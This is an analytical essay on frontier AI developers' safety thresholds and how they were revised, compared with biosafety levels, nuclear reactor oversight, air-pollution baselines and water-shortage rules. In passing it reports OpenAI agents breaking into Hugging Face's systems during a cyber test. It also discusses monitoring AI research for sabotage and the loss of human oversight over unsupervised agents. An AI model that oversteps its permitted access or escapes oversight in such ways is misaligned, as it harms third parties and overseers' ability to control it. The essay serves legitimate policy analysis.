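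Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Pointing to this clause does not answer Mowshowitz's objection that it applied when a rival's recklessness had already made Anthropic's extra risk small, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold.

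The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the rule. "Broken commitment" seems a fair description in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic let people rely on a promise and then withdrew it. But the promise had never required a pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it if it had.

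### Thresholds after the rewrite

Version 3.0 also removed all mention of cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Two months later, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

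Anthropic seems to have had good grounds for caution. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged the model's ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. The company showed good judgement, but its policy failed to cover the danger that arose, so a company under more financial pressure could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any promise.

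OpenAI had a cyber rule with a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had reached this level. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the threshold.

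The new safeguards included stricter isolation, closer monitoring and encryption of the model copies saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). So OpenAI requires more protection for a model at the highest level but can still release it to the public. The broad release came at most about a month after the company's public warning. OpenAI had been preparing for longer, but outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were ready in time or whether the company judged them ready because the model was ready.

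Anthropic's findings on weapons changed even less. Its lower threshold covers models that can significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached this threshold and kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

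In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capabilities in advance. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to extend ASL-3-level protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. The policy recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting it alone. The company therefore has less reason to deny a crossing than it had under the old policy, but admitting one would also achieve less.

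### A delay that no threshold required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that no incident prompted the delay. No threshold in the company's policy called for it either. Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

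Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only two to three days, about 6% of six weeks, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research.

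The same model gives a more favorable result for a measure that sounds smaller. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In the model, keeping this up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. These are projections from one group's model, and nobody can check them against what would otherwise have happened. The delay was also meant to allow time to improve security and alignment, so it matters more whether these have improved by January.

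A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished training one generation of models and been due for a gap anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose the company if it were secretly racing ahead. Outsiders cannot settle the question because they don't have the training schedule from before the decision.

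The delay is a little hard to reconcile with the argument for version 3.0. If Anthropic can delay for six weeks while its rivals continue, its argument against pausing unilaterally applies only to long pauses. In February, it could have promised to accept delays of up to a few weeks when its safeguards were behind, and it apparently could have kept that promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead calls for legislation to control the pace. Its proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up. This resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped, except that it would bind every company.

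### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Developers activated the safeguards they could afford, usually before they had proof of danger. Anthropic says that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost and that it built better filters because of its policy. This is plausible, since a rule that blocks a launch gives many teams the same deadline. But Anthropic might have built the filters anyway to protect its reputation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, so there is no comparable developer without a policy to check this against.

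Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to keep it. Similarly, EU fisheries ministers set catch limits furthest above scientific advice when that advice called for the deepest cuts. But a single company's withdrawal is weak evidence of a general tendency, and Habryka's explanation, that the promise was badly designed from the start, fits equally well.

Two of the largest steps, the restriction of Mythos Preview and the training delay, were taken outside the rules. So was the limited first release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI says it arranged at the US government's request. The rules did not cover every danger, and company leaders filled some of the gaps. Nobody can count the gaps they left, because companies seldom announce that they considered a precaution and decided against it.

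Nearly all of this record, including the known lapses, comes from the companies' own announcements. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of others. The table would therefore omit a developer that tested badly and found nothing, or a model that crossed a threshold unnoticed.

In six of the ten episodes, the company responded as a written rule required. Six successes out of six are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a run of harmless releases. None of the six responses required a company to hold back a model for long, so they are even weaker evidence of what a developer would do if its rule required a halt.

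## AI safety levels compared with staged responses elsewhere

A developer is more likely to take a hard step, such as holding back a model, if easier steps come before it. Anthropic's policy began with this design. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes.

### Biosafety levels

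A laboratory working with harmless bacteria needs only level 1, which requires an ordinary bench and good laboratory practice. Level 2 covers microbes that cause disease but are a moderate hazard to staff, such as salmonella, and adds restricted access and safety cabinets. Level 3 covers microbes that can kill people who inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the building must draw air inwards to help keep microbes from escaping. Level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, and staff must wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

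A laboratory moves up a biosafety level when it decides to work with a more dangerous microbe. The scientist in charge and the institution's own safety staff choose the level, so biosafety involves a good deal of self-assessment. But they start from federal guidance that recommends a level for each well-known microbe, and federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones. As a precaution, a microbe closely related to a level 4 virus stays at level 4 until researchers have enough data to reclassify it.

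A laboratory can finish its containment before a microbe arrives, whereas an AI developer creates the hazard during training and measures it afterwards. Biologists occasionally also create a hazard before measuring it, and biosafety levels work less well in those cases. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They had worked in enhanced biosafety level 3 laboratories, but the next year Canada ruled that such strains belonged at level 4.

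### The Action Matrix for American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses levels to decide how closely to watch a plant. In 2000 it replaced an older system of grades and watch lists, which critics had called subjective, with colour-coded findings. For most faults in a reactor, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red more than that. The NRC's Action Matrix uses these colours to place each plant in one of five columns, shown here in simplified form.

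| Column | What puts a reactor there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two whites | Inspectors check that the plant has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | A yellow, or several whites in one area of safety | A broader inspection, including whether the fault extends to other equipment |
| 4 | A red, several yellows, or a long stay in column 3 | A large team examines the whole plant, and the NRC can order changes |
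| 5 | Performance the NRC finds unacceptable | The plant may not operate |

Plants report some of the figures themselves and can contest a colour, but the NRC decides the colour and when a plant moves back. Arkansas Nuclear One entered column 4 in 2015, after a fatal accident with a 500-ton generator part and the discovery of gaps in its flood protection. It returned to routine inspection in 2018.

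A plant can also skip columns, since one red finding moves it from column 1 to column 4. This is practical because the NRC already has the inspectors and a written procedure for them. The weakness is that the NRC can't assign a colour to a fault until someone notices it. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had a good rating in early 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

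### How Anthropic's levels changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, used each level to describe both a model and its safeguards. ASL-1 was for models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

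Anthropic dismantled this structure in October 2024, according to the changelog in its current policy. From then on, "ASL" referred only to a group of safeguards, so that Anthropic could match protections to a specific capability rather than to a whole class of models. Under the same revision, a model able to survive and spread on its own no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Instead, it would reach a "checkpoint" that called for more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify ASL-3.

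On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Under the old promise, it would have needed to define tests for ASL-4 by then.

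Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept ASLs only as names for existing safeguards. Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for more capable future models, so it describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead. For novel weapons, for example, the argument must show that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This avoids locking in outdated requirements, since a list written in 2023 could easily have required the wrong controls in 2026. But inspectors can check whether a laboratory has a sealed suit far more easily than anyone can judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

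### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI started with four levels, from Low to Critical, and cut them to two in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies both levels to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and, if it could be misused, safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

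The gap between one threshold and the next can be very wide. In OpenAI's self-improvement category, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. One way to reach Critical is to sustain progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Capability gains between these two thresholds don't require a new response.

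Google DeepMind sets separate "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger. In 2025 it narrowed the definitions of these levels to the threats that need the strictest measures, but continued to apply some safeguards before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a second type, tracked capability levels, in some domains. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile been removing levels.

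| | What moves a party up | Who decides | How it comes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Work with a more dangerous microbe | The laboratory's institution, guided by federal advice | It stops the work, or new data show less danger |
| Action Matrix | Worse findings about the plant | The NRC | It fixes the causes and passes an inspection |
| Anthropic's thresholds | A more capable model, or faster AI progress | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The policy sets no condition |
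| OpenAI's High and Critical | A more capable model | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may relax safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a similar model without them |

A reactor can return to a lower level of oversight once its managers fix a fault, which gives them a reason to cooperate with inspectors. AI developers rarely remove a dangerous capability from a model, and the next model is usually more capable, so a move to a higher safety level is close to permanent. This gives a company more reason to resist the move.

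### Why small first steps help

Staged rules are common. Bank regulators restrict a weak bank before they close it, and water utilities ban lawn sprinklers before they ration households. They do this mainly because the strongest responses are expensive. Closing a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million in electricity sales a day at $40 a megawatt-hour. If the NRC could only close a plant or leave it alone, it would hesitate to act on a white finding, and the plant's managers would know that. An extra inspection costs far less, so the NRC can order one after every white finding.

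Acting every time also teaches inspectors to judge faults and plant staff to respond to them before they face a red finding. Managers who have seen the NRC act on a small fault have more reason to expect it to act on a large one.

This reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Every American reactor came under the matrix at about the same time, so nobody can compare similar plants with and without it. Following small steps also does not guarantee following large ones, as the record of EU fisheries ministers shows. The NRC's small steps make its large ones credible partly because it has the legal power to take both.

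OpenAI's experience offers some evidence that practice helps. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and *Path to Astra* (2026) says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards at each launch since. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI chose the tests and might have made these improvements without a High level, but it already had safeguards to build on when Astra reached Critical.

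### Unfinished upper levels

The sealed suits used at biosafety level 4 existed before most of the viruses that now require them were discovered. The upper AI levels had no equivalent safeguards ready. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company responds to a Critical model by halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. A halt is a sensible default when nobody knows what else to do, but no other response would cost the company more.

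OpenAI reached that step in the summer of 2026. During a cyber test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

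This is better than ignoring the rule, and the delays were real. But the finding and the solution arrived together, so the halt required by the rule apparently never had to take effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all of a company's computing, and effective compute doubled every 3.8 months, the company would fall about a month behind. A company with a lead of several months could absorb that delay, but it isn't trivial.

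OpenAI now seems to be moving in the same direction as Anthropic. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation, as a goal.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its top threshold, for automated AI research, based on its overall progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. These judgments can both be true, since the first is about the company's progress and the second is about one model. But some of the policy's duties, such as outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply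 to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. The NRC does not have this problem because a reactor's Action Matrix column applies to the whole plant.

### Uneven and sudden capabilities

A single scale of safety levels works only if dangers tend to rise together, and at OpenAI they did not. OpenAI applied its High rating to biology seven months before it did so for cybersecurity, yet cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical. A company with one overall level would have to either protect against dangers that had not arrived or ignore one that had. Separate thresholds for each danger avoid this problem, so Anthropic was probably right to stop grouping them, though it could still have written several steps for each danger.

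A model may also skip a step. Anthropic's earlier policy covered the case where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, and Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The NRC can manage a jump because its inspectors are already available, but a developer that has not started on the next safeguard needs time to build it.

Less than seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity and its first Critical one, Astra. One safeguard that Anthropic's top threshold calls for is an internal system that finds ways around its weapons filters better than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal on 19 February 2026 and completed it on 6 October, about seven and a half months later. A safeguard that took as long, begun when OpenAI's model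 reached High, would not have been ready when Astra reached Critical.

### Adding smaller steps

One response is to add more steps lower down. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger milder versions of the measures for automated research, but it has not added any. One possible set would use the company's existing metric, which compares the pace of AI progress with the pace it would expect without AI's help.

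| Pace of progress | Possible response |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times the baseline | Log what AI agents do on critical development work, and rehearse the next steps |
| 1.5 times | Give an outside reviewer the unredacted figures and forecasts |
| 1.75 times | Write a safety argument before each large training run |
| 2 times | Carry out Anthropic's current plan in full |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the record gives a rough idea of their effect. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a pace of 1.97 times the baseline. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. At 1.97, all three early steps would have taken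 effect nearly four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met, without anyone having to settle whether the models had already crossed it.

The measure can be late, though. Anthropic told investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Steps based on a late measure can all arrive at once, as the warnings at Davis-Besse did. Some steps should therefore depend on things a company can see immediately, such as how much research its AI agents do without supervision. Others could have fixed dates. The filter-testing system was finished five weeks before the November announcement because Anthropic had set a deadline for it instead of waiting for a threshold to be crossed.

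Steps also have to be far enough apart for a developer to test and respond between them. The gap has to be 14 months if tests come every six months and safeguards take eight. If tests are monthly and responses take a month, two months is enough, and three such steps would have fit between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one. So early steps need to require little work as well as mark little danger. Work on safeguards that take much longer, such as security against the best state hackers, has to start at one of the lowest steps and continue through the rest.

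With more steps, the developer would also make more decisions about itself, and it could cite a long list of completed minor measures when it declined to take a major one. That risk seems worth accepting for measures as easy as logging and rehearsals, but it is a reason not to count them as progress towards a halt unless someone has the authority to order one.

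## Thresholds measured against a fixed point or a moving one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is twice a baseline pace, so changing the baseline would change the threshold even if the multiple stayed the same. Thresholds fall into three main types. An absolute threshold is a stated value with no baseline. A fixed-baseline threshold limits how far the indicator may move from its level at a stated date or under a stated condition. A moving-baseline threshold compares the indicator with something that also changes, such as its own recent trend or a competitor's latest model.

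### Air, credit and fish

The US Clean Air Act combines an absolute threshold with a fixed baseline. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits on pollutants, such as a yearly average of about 100 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre of air. With only these limits, companies could pollute clean countryside up to the limit, so in 1977 Congress also capped increases in areas that already met the national limits. For nitrogen dioxide, the cap in most of these areas is 25 micrograms above the level at a baseline date. An area that started at 20 micrograms can rise to 45, but one that started at 90 can rise only to 100, because the national limit still applies.

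All the new sources in an area share the same 25 micrograms, so a regulator considering the tenth factory adds its pollution to that of the previous nine, even if each increase is small.

Bank regulators use a moving baseline to help decide when banks should hold extra capital. Under the international rules of 2010, they compare the ratio of credit to GDP with its own long-run trend. The suggested extra capital starts once the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and reaches its maximum at 10 points. The baseline moves because economies tend to use more credit as they develop, so every growing country would eventually exceed a fixed limit. But the trend follows the ratio. If credit rises to 150% of GDP when the trend is 140%, the suggested amount is at its maximum. If credit then stays at 150%, the trend rises towards it and the suggested amount falls, although the country is as indebted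 as before.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how a baseline can move without anyone deciding to move it. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. If a stock falls by 20% during each of five successive careers, nobody sees a larger decline than that, but two-thirds of the fish are gone. A 2005 survey found this effect among 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, where old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did.

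### Reference points in the AI frameworks

The table quotes Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that its framework was still the foundation of its approach, but the company has since begun rewriting its rules.

| Developer | Threshold | Key phrase | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
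| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | "relative to a baseline without generative AI" | Fixed |
| Google DeepMind | Faster AI research | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Unclear, because it gives no dates |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Automated research | "double the rate of progress" | The pace without significant help from AI |
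| OpenAI | High in biology | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | Fixed |
| OpenAI | Critical in self-improvement | a fifth of the time of "equivalent progress in 2024" | Fixed |
| OpenAI | High in cyber | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Absolute |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and so look absolute, mainly in cybersecurity and at the Critical level in biology. Even the cybersecurity threshold can move without a change in its wording. A network that counts as reasonably hardened today may count as poorly protected in two years, once defenders have better AI, and a model would then need more skill to reach the same threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to track danger, but it means OpenAI can't keep using a 2025 test.

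Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could drift in the other direction. If the pace of progress rises by 30% a year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but after three years it is 2.2 times what it was. A company that kept adding recent years to its historical baseline might never notice a substantial acceleration.

Fixed baselines avoid this, but they become harder to test against over time. To measure help relative to the best models of 2023, a trial needs a comparison group that uses no newer models. That is hard to arrange now that ordinary search engines show AI-written answers, and some recruits will have learned their biology from recent models. A developer could run the comparison group once and reuse its results, provided it kept recruiting similar people. Otherwise the baseline increasingly becomes a guess about how people would perform without newer models.

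### Ten small steps

Suppose a policy requires new safeguards only when a model provides at least 25% more uplift than its predecessor. If each release provides 10% more uplift than the last, the policy never requires new safeguards, even though uplift after ten releases is 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6 times its original level. If the policy compared every model with the original instead, it would require new safeguards at the third release, when uplift is 33% above the original level.

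The predecessor test also favours companies that release often. If uplift grows 2.6-fold in a year, a developer that makes four evenly spaced releases adds about 27% with each one and exceeds the threshold every time. A developer that makes five adds about 21% with each one and never exceeds it, even though its model at the end of the year is just as dangerous.

Small steps are also hard to detect. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have had almost no chance of detecting a 10% rise. If ten successive models were each compared with the one before in a trial like this, all ten trials could show no significant change. The difference between the tenth model and the original baseline would be much larger, and so easier to detect.

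Google DeepMind handles this fairly well. It decides whether a new version needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one, so increases since then add up. In the example, the third release would get a new assessment, and the company would then judge it against the threshold, which for weapons and cyberattacks has a fixed baseline. This seems a good use of a moving reference point, because it affects only when the company reassesses a model. The framework's weakness is that it calls for a reassessment after "material" increases in performance without giving a number.

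### When a rival has already released the model

Marginal risk is measured from a moving baseline, because it depends on which other models are available. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with internet search and a 5% chance with a model that developer B has released without safeguards. Developer A has an equally capable model. A's model adds 4 percentage points to the attacker's chance compared with a world without AI, but it adds nothing once B's model is available, because the attacker can use that instead.

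This is a serious argument for letting A relax its filters, because they would inconvenience legitimate biologists without stopping anyone who knew about B. Google DeepMind accepts the general point, warning that some safeguards do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

But B can make the same argument about A. If both models lack safeguards, withdrawing either one leaves the attacker's chance at 5%, so each company's marginal risk counts as zero. Withdrawing both would cut it to 1%, so together the companies add 4 percentage points of risk. The problem gets worse with more developers, because each has more rivals to cite.

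American air regulators do roughly the opposite, tightening the rule where the air is already bad. Where pollution exceeds the national limit, a company that wants to build a large new plant must secure cuts elsewhere at least equal to the plant's emissions. Regulators can require this because they have authority over all the plants, whereas no AI developer can make a rival add safeguards. A developer that cites a rival's model could still pay for something that reduces the danger from both models, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

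OpenAI's framework includes a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" it, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this

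The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work between two companies that both adopted it, since neither could go below the other. It is much weaker when another developer has no safeguards. If B blocks half of all dangerous requests, A could drop from blocking 95% to 51%, but if a third developer blocks none, A could drop to 1%. The first condition might still stop A, but A judges for itself whether that condition is met, and removing its filters would hardly raise the total risk when an unprotected model is already available.

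Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group is also supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence the decision without any public acknowledgement.

Google DeepMind's version has fewer limits. Its framework suggests that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards, and it can allow security that only matches what other developers apply to comparable models. If every developer followed that rule, they could all stay at the lowest common level of protection.

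Besides its promises tied to competitors' conduct, Anthropic has rules for using marginal risk as a justification. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors, must both approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. That promise is the best feature of the three approaches. A company can reasonably consider rivals' models when choosing a response, but they have no bearing on whether its own model can help someone build a weapon. If they also affect whether the company decides that its model has crossed a threshold, the public may never learn that the whole industry has crossed it.

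### Doubling the rate of progress

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research measured speed against a fixed, dated baseline. It covered a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", as Williams and Freund describe it. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April, saying in the policy's changelog that the changes were mostly clarifications, with some of substance, to better reflect its underlying intent. In July it reworded the threshold again, saying that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and has "proven difficult to operationalize".

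The July version removes the dates. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

This removes some false alarms, because a company can speed up by buying more computers, without any recursive improvement. It also allows the threshold to rise. Suppose the pace from 2018 to 2024 was 1, and it rose to 1.5 in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. The threshold is 2 under the February wording but 3 under the July wording. Whether 2025 belongs in the baseline depends on how much AI contributed that year, which is hard to judge. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August report that the 2025 speed-up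 came from other factors, but it also called its models a key factor in the faster trends up to the report's cut-off date.

Even when the baseline is settled, people can still disagree about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. A threshold at 2 falls inside that range, while OpenAI's multiple of 5 is well outside it. There would be less argument about whether a company had reached the higher threshold, but a company that sustained five times the 2024 pace for six months would already have made two and a half years' progress. The lower threshold is better for an early warning, even though people will dispute it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was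 low from the July models that might already have crossed the threshold, which is about what one would want from a timely warning.

Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. The ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example comes from threefold gains in each of computing power and algorithms. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth, or 81-fold, into one. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

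Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that Anthropic would need about ten times as much, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain but thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

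### A constant pace sustained by AI

The July revision settled a question raised inside Anthropic about whether the threshold is crossed when the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it is not. It argues that if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

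For example, growth in computing power might slow so much that, without AI, progress would fall to half the baseline pace. If AI then doubled that pace, the measured pace would still be 1, equal to the baseline. Dangerous capabilities would arrive no sooner than people expected, and work on safeguards that take eight months to build would not need to start earlier. Counting this as crossing the threshold would set off an alarm about acceleration even though progress was no faster than the baseline.

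However, the pace can stay steady while AI's share of the work changes rapidly. Cotra points out that each discovery takes more effort than the last while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain a faster pace. It may also have to increase to maintain an unchanged pace if other inputs are slowing. The pace could also rise suddenly. If the company in the example bought enough computing power to restore the old trend, AI's doubling would take the pace from 1 to 2, and the company would cross the threshold without improving its models.

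Overseeing AI's work is a problem whether or not progress is getting faster. Zinner quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses AI to accelerate its work. For this threshold, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for sabotage and security threats. The need for that depends on how much of the work AI does unsupervised. Anthropic would also reach the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. That would cover complete automation, but a company could hand over most of its research well before then.

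Anthropic was therefore right to exclude a constant pace from a threshold about acceleration, but it should have a separate threshold for AI's share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes reporting a possible indicator, the share of AI research that AI performs, along with how well people oversee its agents. This share is hard to define because a model might write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. A threshold based on which decisions AI makes without human approval would be harder to calculate than one based on its share of code, but it would better serve the purpose of the logging.

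## Published indicators and confidential AI determinations

Only the developer can see most of the evidence behind capability thresholds, such as logs showing how much of its research is done by unsupervised AI, so outsiders usually have to take the company's word for the result. Under the rules for sharing the Colorado River, by contrast, anyone can follow a determination from the measurement to the response.

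### A lake that anyone can check

The Colorado River supplies water to more than 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its main dams, publishes a monthly forecast called the 24-Month Study. According to the Southern Nevada Water Authority's *Drought and shortage*, the August forecast matters most. If it projects that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, will be at or below 1,075 feet above sea level on 1 January, the Interior Secretary declares a shortage for the coming year. Rules from 2007 and 2019 set how much water each user then gives up, with larger cuts at lower lake levels.

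The first declaration came on 16 August 2021. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation announces 2022 operating conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2021) gives the forecast as 1,065.85 feet, about nine feet below the trigger. Arizona had to give up 512,000 acre-feet in 2022 (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), or 18% of its annual share. Nevada gave up 21,000 (7%) and Mexico 80,000 (5%). Anyone with the forecast and the schedule of cuts could have worked out these figures four and a half months before the cuts took effect, and in January could also compare the forecast with the lake's actual level.

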